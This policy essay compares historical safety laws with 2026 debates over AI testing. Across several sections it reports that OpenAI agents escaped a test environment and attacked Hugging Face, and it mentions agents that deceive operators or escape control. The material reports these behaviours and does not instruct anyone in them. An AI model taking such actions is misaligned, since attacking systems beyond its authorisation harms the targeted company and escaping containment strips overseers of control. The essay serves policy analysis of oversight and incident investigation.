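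A less obvious problem was that the investigators needed to be invited again. They write that they knew their report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their findings and deserve credit for disclosing this influence, but investigators who depend on invitations have a reason to be lenient with the developers who invite them.

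Their access did improve as they worked. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice and gave them a broader set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps. The extra time let them correct at least one misunderstanding. Until the third visit, they thought a recurring word in the messages meant a phase of a joint project, when it was an agent's name.

OpenAI's cooperation was probably better than most developers would have offered, but it was voluntary. METR wanted a more regular arrangement. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR proposed that companies log cases of agents misbehaving and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers conducting or reviewing the investigations.

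CyberScoop reports that 15 state attorneys general asked OpenAI for more information. On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wrote to OpenAI on behalf of a Senate subcommittee that oversees disaster management. According to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*, he asked 16 detailed questions, demanded documents by 1 October and complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details". His questions covered OpenAI's policies and its handling of rogue agents, which METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine.

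### What the government institutes contributed

UK AISI had already tested one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI cited that evaluation, which showed that such models were increasingly able to carry out long, complex cyber operations. The institute ran the tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. OpenAI said the incident implied that these abilities carried over to real systems.

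The British work therefore helped people understand how serious the attack was, and it was available at once because the institute had done it beforehand. It did not explain the attack, because testing how far a model can get through a simulated network is little help in predicting whether it will attack a real company without being asked.

CAISI has no known role in the investigation. OpenAI named CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood as outside participants but no government tester, though it did not say its list was complete. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says the centre kept a low profile on safety testing while companies disclosed attacks by their models. CAISI may have helped in private, but if so, nothing it learned has become public.

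The centre had already stopped publishing its assessments when the attack happened. Chris Fall's resignation as director became public on the day OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face. In August Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the missing director and the halt in publication, but his letter (Khanna, 2026) was about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, not the attack.

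As far as anyone outside government can tell, CAISI made no difference to the investigation. Its staff may have had the skills to help, but CAISI could not demand transcripts, and OpenAI does not appear to have invited it in.

The administration then brought the centre closer to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters item about a report by The Information, describes a plan in October to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and to National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Some critics told the Associated Press that politics might influence the centre's findings, while others thought the move could bring it more prominence and money. Both could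 happen, since an office that answers to the president's staff may get a bigger budget but have less freedom to report findings that embarrass them.

### Voluntary arrangements in August and September

The White House's voluntary testing framework of August came from the executive order of 2 June, so it was planned before the attack. CNA reports that CAISI (by then renamed CAISSI) plays a role in this testing.

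In September President Trump asked leading AI companies to join a voluntary safety accord and undertake "tremendous self-policing". When the accord was signed on 29 September, the Associated Press reported that it covered internal controls, an external auditor and a company board committee. The accord followed reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, so the attack probably contributed to it. But the Associated Press also notes that Trump made a series of policy changes after an Anthropic engineer resigned and warned of the dangers of AI. The attack was one of several alarming events that summer and autumn, so it is hard to attribute any one measure to it.

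By November the administration had still not said how it would check that companies were following the accord. An external auditor could catch careless practices, but a company that controls the auditor's access can withhold the most embarrassing material. Auditors would then face much the same problem that METR and Redwood had, with less public attention to encourage companies to be open.

### The bills and frameworks in Congress

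By the start of December 2026, Congress had passed no law requiring AI models to be tested. The several proposals before it differed in who would examine the models and what would happen to a developer that refused.

| Measure | Who would test | Powers | Existing bodies it would use | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework, August | Government agencies | None over a developer that declines | CAISSI and security agencies | Order of 2 June, before the attack |
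| Voluntary accord, September | Companies and external auditors | None | None named | After the attack |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July | No tester specified | Homeland Security Secretary could order a shutdown | Department of Homeland Security | Draft dated before the attack was public |
| Senator Cantwell's framework, October | Government and independent testers | Duties to allow testing and report incidents, with penalties undecided | NIST, CAISSI's parent | After the attack, following an earlier bill on CAISI |
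| American AI Security Act, November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Compulsory review before release | NSA, with Commerce writing the rules | Announced after the attack |
| Reworked FRONTIER Act, November | Auditors, for AI that helps build new AI | Duties to disclose, report and undergo audits | Unclear | Revision of an earlier bill |

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models on the Homeland Security Secretary's order. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the sponsors named the attack as an example, although the draft was dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

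The bill's text reflects its earlier drafting. It would require developers to report serious events, including a loss of control, only when these happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a structured test, so the bill might not have required OpenAI to report the attack, even though the bill cites it. This is an example of advocates attaching an existing proposal to an event that it does not quite fit.

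Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released a six-point framework on 7 October, but no bill text. NIST would set standards for the riskiest models, and government and independent experts would continuously test those models. According to MeriTalk, auditors would also have to verify that a developer met the standards before it could release a covered model. Developers would have to give testers and auditors the access they needed, including access to investigate serious incidents, and report any loss of control over agents.

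Cantwell's framework addresses more of what happened in July than the other proposals do. Its standards would have to cover the risk of agents escaping their test environments. It would also require the kind of access that OpenAI gave METR and Redwood voluntarily. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a committee aide suggested that government experts might be best placed to test whether models help with biological or nuclear weapons, while independent testers might have the expertise to check whether agents deceive their operators or escape. This division matches what happened after the attack, when outside researchers supplied most of the independent analysis.

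Roll Call also reports that earlier in 2026 Cantwell had co-sponsored a bill by Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, that would put NIST's AI centre into law and direct it to develop voluntary testing standards. By October her framework called for required standards, backed by testing and audits. She still wanted NIST to set them, so the existing institution influenced her choice of standard-setter. The events of the intervening months probably influenced her move from voluntary to required standards. The aide said that enforcement was still undecided and could include civil or criminal penalties.

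The FRONTIER Act is the least settled of these proposals. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, who had published a broad AI draft together in June, wrote its first version. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was revising it and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would override only state AI laws that are weaker than the federal one. It would expand safety incident reporting and require disclosure and audits where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. It is unclear who would oversee the auditors, though the June draft would have had CAISI license them.

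### Why the National Security Agency?

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November, after Gottheimer announced it on 18 September. Under the bill, the NSA, which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, would review covered models before their first release and again before developers deployed a substantially modified version. It would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would have to hand over information about training, safety tests and release plans.

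The NSA would have 30 days for each review and could take another 30. A developer could then generally release the model only if it had followed the agency's recommendations, though MeriTalk reports that the developer could also go ahead if the government missed its deadline. As with the sixty-day rule in the 1938 drug law, the protection would depend on having enough skilled reviewers. METR and Redwood needed four weeks to produce their report, which mostly covered a single week of agents' behaviour.

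Gottheimer argued on 17 November that private testing organizations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. This is a reasonable argument for a public tester over METR, but not for the NSA over CAISI, whose agreements with developers already allowed classified testing.

The bill's list of dangers is a partial explanation, since the NSA has deep expertise in cyberattacks. Officials had also already given the agency a large role. In May, Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026) relayed American press reports that the NSA had access to Anthropic's Mythos model and was testing it. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that, around the time of the June order, the White House published a national security memo whose section on AI threats mentioned security officials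 but left out CAISI. The bill therefore followed the administration's preference when it gave the job to the NSA.

CAISI's small budget and weak political standing probably mattered too, though Gottheimer does not seem to have said so publicly. A legislator who wanted mandatory reviews to begin soon might well have preferred a large agency with a secure budget.

Congress could give CAISI the power to demand access and let it call on the NSA for classified cyber work. NSA experts already work with CAISI on the TRAINS taskforce, which by May 2026 included participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

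Relying on the NSA would have drawbacks. As a civilian body, CAISI could share its findings with the public and other researchers. Analysts told the Hindustan Times that this sharing was unlikely to continue if security agencies gained control. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration's treatment of model safety as a national security matter overshadowed risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The NSA also breaks into foreign computers, so it would have its own uses for a model that is good at hacking.

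The review might also have missed the July attack. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype that drove it, so a pre-release review might not have applied unless Commerce's rules counted internal use as deployment. METR and Redwood attribute roughly 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had already shown GPT-5.6 to the government before its wider release. An NSA review would have been a good way to measure how dangerous these models could be if a criminal or foreign spy used them. But the July attack happened because OpenAI lost control of agents during its own tests, and addressing that requires rules on how developers contain and monitor models before any release.

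### The November elections and the new caucus

The elections of November 2026 gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Lau and colleagues put the margins at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. They cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. The question combined several issues, and a voter angry about a data centre's electricity use may not care about testing models. Still, the result strongly suggested that concern about AI was no longer limited to specialists.

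The change makes a mandate more likely, but passing one would still be hard. Cantwell could return as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee and turn her framework into a bill. But most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so Democrats would need some Republican votes. Democrats are also well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto by President Trump. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress begins in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

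Democrats had also not agreed on who would lead the work. Hakeem Jeffries, who was set to become speaker of the House, had declined in October to rule out a special panel on AI. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against such a panel to protect their committees' jurisdiction. On 1 December Senate Democrats kept Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI.

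Attention was already shifting to AI chips. In November a scandal over Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, led lawmakers of both parties to seek stricter export controls in the year-end defence bill. That bill is an attractive place to attach other measures because it must pass in some form, but lawmakers were pushing for limits on chips rather than tests of models. Nvidia also became a priority for the investigations Democrats promised for 2027, though they planned to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents as well.

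That month House members from both parties formed the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and by Moran, the co-sponsor of the Kill Switch Act. More than two dozen members had joined by 1 December. When an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, the caucus plans to use its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to quickly assess the cause and advise Congress.

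A caucus is an informal group of legislators with no laboratory and no power to demand a company's records. Its contacts could help it find the right experts in the first days of a crisis, when members would otherwise hear mainly from the company involved. But after the July attack, those experts would have been working for OpenAI or at its invitation.

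## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares nine cases, from the tetanus deaths of 1901 to the AI incidents of 2026. Capacity here means public testing capacity.

| Case | Capacity before the crisis | Legal authority before it | Uses the capacity served | Time from crisis to mandate | Earlier test or practice in the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological medicines, US, 1901 | Hygienic Laboratory, which could measure antitoxin | None over sales | Shaping the law, carrying it out | Under a year | No, its standards came later |
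| Coal mines, US, 1907 | None until federal explosives tests began in 1908 | None; right to inspect from 1941 | Limiting harm, shaping the law, carrying it out | About 45 years for some mines, 62 for all underground coal mines | Yes, approved explosives and equipment |
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, US, 1937 | FDA inspectors and chemists | Could seize mislabelled or adulterated products | Limiting harm, shaping the law, carrying it out | 8 months | Food-dye certification, but not the review of new drugs |
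| Flammable clothing, US, 1940s | A test by the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), and a trade test it advised on | None | Shaping the law | About 6 years from the 1947 hearings, to a ban on fabrics that failed | Yes, the trade's test |
| Thalidomide, US, 1961 | FDA drug reviewers | Could hold up drugs without adequate safety data | Limiting harm, carrying out the law; influence on its content disputed | Under 11 months, to a stronger mandate | Antibiotic testing, and perhaps the review of effectiveness |
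| Thalidomide, Britain, 1961 | None; expert committee from 1964 | None | Shaping the law, carrying it out | Nearly 7 years | Yes, review before trials and before sale |
| Thalidomide, West Germany, 1961 | No drug reviewers, but a laboratory for serums and vaccines | Registration of paperwork | Shaping the law | Nearly 15 years | Yes, serum and vaccine rules and a 1971 guideline |
| Block on Anthropic's models, US, 2026 | CAISI | None, though export officials had some | Helping to lift the restriction; role in imposing it disputed | No mandate by December 2026 | None |
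| Hugging Face attack, US, 2026 | CAISI and UK AISI | None | UK AISI's earlier tests helped show how serious the attack was | No mandate by December 2026 | None |

Testing capacity was least often used to find the cause of the harm. In the medicine and AI cases, people outside the national testing bodies found it: city officials in St. Louis, the American Medical Association's chemists, a paediatrician in Hamburg, researchers at Amazon, and OpenAI's staff with the investigators they invited. People who treat patients or run systems usually see a harm first, and they often have the records needed to explain it.

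### Capacity and the speed of legislation

Congress passed the laws of 1902, 1938 and 1962 within a year of the alarm that prompted them, and each time a federal body already had relevant expertise. Britain and West Germany had no drug reviewers in 1961 and took years longer. This contrast is weaker evidence that capacity speeds up legislation than it appears, because all three fast laws had another advantage. The leading manufacturers wanted licensing in 1902, and Congress was already working on major drug bills in 1937 and 1962.

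The coal and clothing cases are evidence against the idea. The federal government tested explosives for more than forty years before any federal law made its approvals compulsory, and NBS seems to have had a usable fabric test six years before the 1953 Act. The Public Health Service knew far more in 1914 than it had in 1902, but it never got the stronger biologics law it asked for that year. Expertise can even delay a law, as Britain's drug committee probably did by giving ministers a reason to wait.

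Testing capacity built before a crisis may save some time once politicians and industry accept that a law is coming, but it seems to do much less to bring them to that point.

### Capacity and the content of the law

The evidence that capacity shapes what a law requires is stronger. In six of the seven cases before 2026, lawmakers adopted an existing test or procedure, or extended one to more products, although in the clothing case the trade had developed the test.

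Companies were already following most of these practices. Dye makers had their batches certified before 1938, and British drug companies had submitted their products to the committee for four years before the Medicines Act. Making such a practice compulsory put little extra burden on them, so they had little reason to fight it. Food-dye certification and antibiotic testing also had nothing to do with the disasters that helped the 1938 and 1962 laws pass.

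The best-known provisions originated outside the testing bodies. No known version of the 1938 clause on new drugs predates the deaths. The requirement to prove effectiveness entered the 1962 law through an inquiry into prices, and the 1969 limit on coal dust drew on British research. Testing bodies therefore seem to have influenced a law's technical details more than its ambition. Those details can matter a great deal. Flannelette pyjamas, for example, passed the 1953 clothing test.

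### Capacity after the law passes

The best-supported claim is that testing capacity makes a law work. The effectiveness of the sixty-day rule of 1938 depended on the FDA's reviewers. The Hygienic Laboratory developed inspections and product standards from a short statute that specified very little. West Germany lacked reviewers under its 1961 law, and officials registered medicines without judging whether they were safe.

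Capacity alone was still not enough. Federal inspectors could report the coal dust at Centralia but had no power to make anyone remove it. The FDA's review of heart drugs stalled around 1970 even though the agency had expert reviewers and full legal power, and better management fixed part of the problem.

These cases also show that a government can build some capacity after a crisis. Britain had a working committee about two years after thalidomide, and West Germany planned to recruit most of its reviewers as its new law came in. Having experts beforehand saves the time needed to find and train them, which matters most when people are still using the dangerous product.

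### Regulators and laboratories without power

The FDA was already a regulator in 1937 and 1961, and the crises of those years increased its power. Its authority let it succeed in ways the public noticed. Frances Kelsey could hold up thalidomide's approval, whereas a laboratory with the same doubts but no authority could only have published a warning.

Outcomes varied more for laboratories without legal power. The Hygienic Laboratory's parent agency received the power to license manufacturers. The Bureau of Mines gained enforcement powers slowly and lost them to a separate agency in 1973. NBS never enforced the clothing law, because Congress gave that job to the Federal Trade Commission. In 2026 Commerce Department export officials acted against Anthropic, and the leading bill for compulsory reviews would assign those reviews to the National Security Agency. A laboratory's methods can therefore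 become law without the laboratory gaining any power. That may work well enough if the agency in charge has people who understand the test and can change it when it fails.

### Missing cases and official histories

All these comparisons share the bias of histories that start from a famous law. The failed biologics bill of 1914 is easy to find only because it is part of the story of the successful 1902 law. If Congress did nothing many other times when a capable laboratory was ready, the table overstates how useful capacity was.

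A loose definition of "crisis" also makes it easy to find one before a law. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* notes that scholars have applied the idea to investigative journalism, to sudden disasters such as the Bhopal gas leak, and to slow ones such as thalidomide. Finance has the same problem. Trebbi (2024), in *Discussion of “Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?”*, points out that American banking crises covered 12 of the 102 years from 1915 to 2016. Adding currency and inflation crises raises the total to 32 years, nearly one in three.

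*The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021), a law review article, concludes that predicting which events will trigger a law is nearly impossible. Its seven case studies, from the Federal Reserve Act of 1913 to the CARES Act of 2020, include laws that followed close elections, a bank merger and a pandemic. But all seven are laws that passed, so they provide little evidence about events that failed to produce one.

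Agencies also write their own histories. FDA's *The 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* says the agency sought "needed changes in the law" and that campaigners helped push "a reluctant Congress". Both descriptions may be fair, but they assume the agency was right about what was needed. The same caution applies to the minister who praised Britain's drug committee and to the directors who reported the Hygienic Laboratory's success. Dated drafts and inspection results are more reliable, because people wrote them before they knew the outcome.

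### How often disasters lead to learning

Thomas Birkland's research on disasters covers a wider range of events, including some from which officials learned very little. *Review of Lessons of Disaster* (Reiners, 2007) explains that Birkland counts a policy change, such as a new law, as learning only if policymakers deliberately used new information revealed by the disaster to design better policy.

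In *Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland looked for signs of learning in *New York Times* stories about earthquakes and hurricanes from January 1990 to October 2002. He checked whether the stories discussed policy, engineering and science or only basic facts such as a storm's wind speed. News coverage is an indirect measure of learning, because engineers and officials can learn from reports that newspapers ignore. The book also has chapters on the September 11 attacks and aviation security.

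Birkland's history of disaster law is more direct evidence. Specialists had long agreed that the best way to reduce losses is to act before a disaster, for instance through building codes and limits on where people build. Congress wrote this aim into the Stafford Act of 1988, but the Act made money available only after a disaster. From 1988 to mid-1996, spending on such measures under the Act was less than 2 per cent of spending on general disaster relief. A law passed in 2000 added a fund for work done in advance, though Birkland thought it too small to do much about moderate or large disasters.

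He concluded that officials had not changed their behaviour, because quick and generous relief benefits them more politically than prevention does. In 1997 the federal disaster agency had started Project Impact, which helped communities prepare. Supporters credited it with limiting the damage from a 2001 earthquake in Seattle, but the programme was too new for firm evidence, and the Bush administration ended it that year. Experts had got their idea into law, but funding and political support for acting on it remained weak.

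Birkland, in *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?* (2013), says that reports on disasters lead to real learning "not very often". He gives no count, but he describes five common patterns:

- Congress changes policy without trying to learn from the event, as it did with the USA Patriot Act after September 11.
- Investigators produce an incomplete report that states the obvious or protects officials. Birkland's example is the White House report on Hurricane Katrina.
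- Policy changes, but has little to do with what investigators recommend. The government launched the Department of Homeland Security two days before it set up the September 11 commission.
- Investigators do careful work and nothing changes, as happens after some air accidents.
- Careful investigation leads to well-designed changes. After the space shuttle *Columbia* was lost in 2003, the investigation led NASA to inspect heat shields much more closely and to protect the wings from falling foam.

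The Patriot Act is further evidence that Congress can act fast without much expert analysis. The older safety laws are harder to classify because one statute can combine several patterns. The 1962 controls on human trials come close to Birkland's idea of learning because they addressed how thalidomide had reached American patients, but the effectiveness requirement in the same law does not fit that idea. The 1967 clothing amendments led to real learning, but it came from years of collecting burned clothes, not from a single disaster.

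### Romano's iron law

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, is much more critical of laws made in a crisis. In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (2014), she argues that voters and the media press Congress to act on a financial crisis before anyone understands its causes. Legislators then adopt "off-the-rack" proposals that advocates had often designed for other problems, and the resulting law is very hard to repeal.

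One of her examples is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed accounting scandals. It required outside auditors to vouch for a company's internal financial controls. Congress copied this rule from a 1991 banking law without studying whether it suited public companies of every type and size, and took eight years to exempt the smallest ones. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the global financial crisis, left many decisions to regulators, requiring them to write 400 rules. They had missed 104 deadlines by the law's first anniversary.

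Romano would make laws passed after a crisis expire after about five or six years unless Congress renewed them following a review by independent experts. By then people should know more about what caused the crisis and what the law had done.

Romano (2024), in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, tested part of this argument on 25 important banking laws passed between 1927 and 2010. Ten passed during one of three banking crises or within two years of its end. By her dates, these periods cover 21 of the 84 years, so important laws passed about twice as often in them as at other times. She also found that the ten laws clustered in time, which was almost inevitable because she had classified them by date. The other 15 laws passed outside the crisis periods, so a history of crises alone would miss most of the important legislation.

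Her measures of the laws' text suggest that crisis laws contain more regulation, are more complex and lead to more rules, though one of the three crises had a much smaller effect than the others. Trebbi doubts that text-based measures can show this. He compared one with an estimate of what companies spend on compliance and found that the text measure could not distinguish deregulation from regulation in oil and gas. The two measures agreed more closely for hospitals.

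He also argues that a crisis can teach legislators something important, and that the right response may be complicated. To prove that a rule was a mistake, a critic would have to show what the right rule would have been. Romano's paper does not attempt this, and Romano accepts that more regulation is not necessarily bad policy.

*The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* challenges her account of where the proposals come from. In its case studies, advocates rarely got their ideas through Congress without substantial changes, because they had to win over temporary coalitions. The 1938 drug law fits this pattern, since Congress replaced Copeland's plan for positive clearance with the sixty-day rule. The 1953 clothing law fits it less well, because Congress adopted the trade's test almost unchanged.

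John Coffee, another law professor, has objected to automatic expiry. By Romano's account, he thinks crises give scattered investors a rare chance to defeat organized business interests, which would dominate any later review. He also thinks regulators gradually correct the worst mistakes. Romano replies that unions, pension funds and trial lawyers are well organized too, and that correcting the auditing rule took an act of Congress. Her reply weakens Coffee's claim about self-correction, but the history of coal mining partly supports his worry about business. Mine owners had a lot to lose from a strong law, while the public seems to have had little patience to demand one, and an expiry date would have given the owners regular chances to weaken it.

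### Whether expertise corrects haste

Romano does not think expertise would solve the problem. She cites the Basel accords, international agreements on how much capital banks must hold to absorb losses. Central bankers and regulators negotiated them over years, with expert staff and little pressure from the press. But the rules treated home mortgages and government bonds as especially safe, which encouraged banks around the world to hold large amounts of the same assets. When mortgage assets collapsed, the damage spread globally. Negotiators had also traded favours, so Japan, the United States and European countries each got a preferred asset counted as top-quality capital.

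This is a serious objection to relying on experts, but it applies less to medicines than to banking. Banks change what they do in response to a rule, so a good rule can soon become a bad one. Diethylene glycol, by contrast, is as poisonous now as it was in 1937. AI is probably closer to banking, because developers change their models quickly and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were reacting to a test.

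Experts can also produce a ready-made proposal, such as the FDA's food-dye system. That system did little harm because it was already working on the same products. The clothing test and the auditing rule were each designed for a narrow purpose, and they caused trouble when Congress applied them much more widely. An existing practice is a safer basis for a hurried law if it has already worked on the products the law will cover.

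A crisis does not give an agency everything it wants. In 1938, the FDA wanted control of drug advertising, but Congress gave it to the Federal Trade Commission.

### Agency and industry motives in 1906

The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 is missing from the table because no single disaster led to it, but some of the best evidence on motives concerns it. Law and Libecap (2006), in *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, compared three explanations: that the law protected consumers, that companies used it against their rivals, and that officials and journalists promoted it for their own benefit. They found some truth in all three.

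The Bureau of Chemistry, the FDA's forerunner, had published studies of adulterated food since 1887. By the mid-1890s it was clear that the Bureau would enforce any federal law, so its head, Harvey Wiley, had a lot to gain from one. He gave talks to women's clubs, ran well-publicized experiments in which department employees ate preservatives, and worked closely with Samuel Hopkins Adams, a journalist investigating patent medicines. The Bureau also supplied campaigners with chemical analyses of those medicines.

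Some of the campaigners' claims were well founded. Chemists had repeatedly found watered milk and butter mixed with margarine. Claims that processed foods were poisoning people had much less support, and scientists disagreed about whether preservatives were harmful. The Bureau's laboratory work was therefore better evidence that sellers were deceiving customers than that their food was making people ill.

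Industry rivalries helped create the bills and also helped block them. Makers of cream of tartar baking powder wanted rules that would hurt their cheaper competitors, who used alum. Distillers of straight whiskey wanted labels that would expose blended whiskey as a mixture. Each side could usually stop a bill that favoured the other, so nineteen years passed between the Bureau's first studies and the law.

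Law and Libecap then compared the Senate's March 1903 vote on whether to consider a similar bill with its February 1906 vote on the bill that became law. In their data, the share of senators voting yes rose from 32 to 71 per cent. In 1903, senators from states with a large patent medicine industry or with blended whiskey producers were significantly less likely to vote yes, after allowing for party and ideology. By 1906, neither link was statistically significant, and senators from states with a strong women's temperance movement had become significantly more likely to vote yes. Senators from straight whiskey states supported the legislation both times.

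Law and Libecap attribute the change to the magazine exposés that began in late 1905, which made it politically risky for senators to side with the bill's opponents. That is plausible, but they compared only two votes, which were on different questions. President Roosevelt's support could explain part of the change, since the vote had also become more partisan. Either way, the Bureau's expertise had been available for years before the politics changed.

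The law disappointed most of the groups that had wanted it. Wiley reportedly enforced it in ways that favoured straight whiskey, but his successors did not, so the distillers gained no lasting advantage. Patent medicine makers mostly escaped control because the Bureau struggled to win in court. The Bureau had more success when it helped companies improve their products or certified their quality, because the companies also benefited.

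Law and Libecap suggest that the Bureau may have been the only lasting winner, though it remained fairly small until the late 1930s. Wiley's ambition helped pass the law and secure his agency's future, but the Bureau still lacked the power to control the medicines that had alarmed the public.

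## Is readiness for a crisis the main value of voluntary AI testing institutes?

Governments can value CAISI and UK AISI for the testing they do now, or for what they could do once a crisis made a mandate possible. Routine testing needs skilled evaluators and companies willing to fix the faults those evaluators find. Readiness also needs spare staff, legal plans and a recognized role in an emergency, all of which can look wasteful in a year without a crisis.

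### The case for readiness

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI make the broadest argument for readiness. They assume that AI might transform society within ten years as much as the industrial revolution did, and that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how dangerous they will be. They also assume that a technology with that much military importance will need some government oversight, and that the institutions to provide it will take years to build. They conclude that governments should avoid strict rules for now and spend heavily on the people, information and legal powers they would need to regulate well later.

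They distrust early rules because governments are bad at predicting technology. Congress passed a law on home taping in 1992, for example, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost at once. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described their proposal in his newsletter, *Import AI 456* (2026), as governments investing now in tools they might need in a future crisis. The essay's argument is a little wider, since a government could also decide to regulate because of a worrying test result.

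The older cases give some support to the assumption about time. Britain's drug committee took about two years to set up. A testing body founded after a crisis would therefore probably be too late to help write a law passed as quickly as the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962, though it might be ready in time to help carry it out.

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, recommends that CAISI lead the US government's work on AI risks with a budget of $59.2 million a year. It also recommends that officials prepare a plan for compulsory testing and information-sharing in case voluntary cooperation fails. Congress could work from that plan if new regulation became politically possible.

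*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, sets out a larger plan for a centre called CAISI+. The centre would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up, then $67 million to $155 million a year. Its director would be the president's principal adviser on AI risks and could call emergency meetings of senior national security officials. FAS's timetable has the centre taking more than 18 months to reach full strength, which is a good reason to start early.

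In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) tried to assess how much a government could improvise in an AI crisis. They listed 65 capabilities a government might need, such as containing a model already in use, and rated 13 of them against a range of imagined crises. In the vast majority of cases, they judged that the government could not act in time without specific preparation. The researchers made the ratings themselves, with at most two ratings per capability, and present them as an illustration of the method.

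A tentative result from the pilot suggests that existing agencies are better able to improvise in crises involving cyberattacks or biological weapons than in those where developers lose control of an AI system. NIST says the risks its centre, CAISI, will concentrate on include cyberattacks and biological weapons. If the pilot is right, CAISI may be preparing most for the emergencies in which other agencies can already help the most.

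### Chatham House's three crises

The case for readiness also draws on crises in other fields. Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for Chatham House, compare the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry attack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic. They attribute the financial response not only to existing institutions and expertise, but also to the fact that all the major economies suffered together and a few authorities could act quickly. Because all these conditions held at once, the financial crisis cannot show how much the institutions mattered by themselves. Poorer countries had little say in the rules that followed, so existing institutions also affected whose interests the new rules served.

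WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost the National Health Service £92 million and the world an estimated $8 billion. Britain had recently set up the National Cyber Security Centre, which coordinated with the private companies that led the first response. Wilkinson and colleagues take this as evidence that technical credibility can give even a new body authority in a crisis. Afterwards, Britain centralized its response to cyber emergencies.

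But an independent researcher stopped WannaCry from spreading that evening by buying an internet domain name. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw two months earlier, but many organizations, including parts of the health service, had not installed it. Routine maintenance would have prevented much more of the damage than a better emergency response, so WannaCry is at least as good an argument for present work as for readiness.

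Chatham House uses COVID-19 as its example of failure. The World Health Organization had experts and emergency procedures, and it declared an international emergency in January 2020, but it could not make governments follow its advice, and they responded separately. Wilkinson and colleagues also blame disputes over the origin of the virus and the politicization of expert advice. The official death toll passed 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million.

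Mengesha and colleagues report that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but that the country's plans before COVID-19 did not account for a virus that people could spread without symptoms. They conclude that governments should favour capabilities that would help in many kinds of crisis. For an AI institute, that would mean putting general skills, such as reading an agent's records or setting up a new test quickly, ahead of a detailed plan for one imagined disaster.

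### The value of present work

Routine testing has already produced results. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic reported that CAISI and UK AISI had helped them find vulnerabilities in their defences against jailbreaks. Anthropic added that the institutes had helped strengthen its security, monitoring and response procedures. Later that month CAISI published a comparison of American models with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which found DeepSeek's models more expensive and easier to attack, according to Egan and colleagues. Such comparisons help agencies decide what to buy and use, whether or not Congress passes a law.

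The work continued in 2026, when UK AISI found several vulnerabilities in new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and CAISI tested Fable's improved safeguards. Companies and other governments can use shared methods, such as NIST's draft on measuring how much an AI system adds to a user's abilities, without bringing in an American tester.

Testing can also serve as a warning. Egan and colleagues argue that cheaper, foreign or openly available models reliably show a new ability soon after an advanced model does. A tester who sees a dangerous cyber skill in an unreleased model can therefore give hospitals and power companies some time to prepare, even if nobody delays its release.

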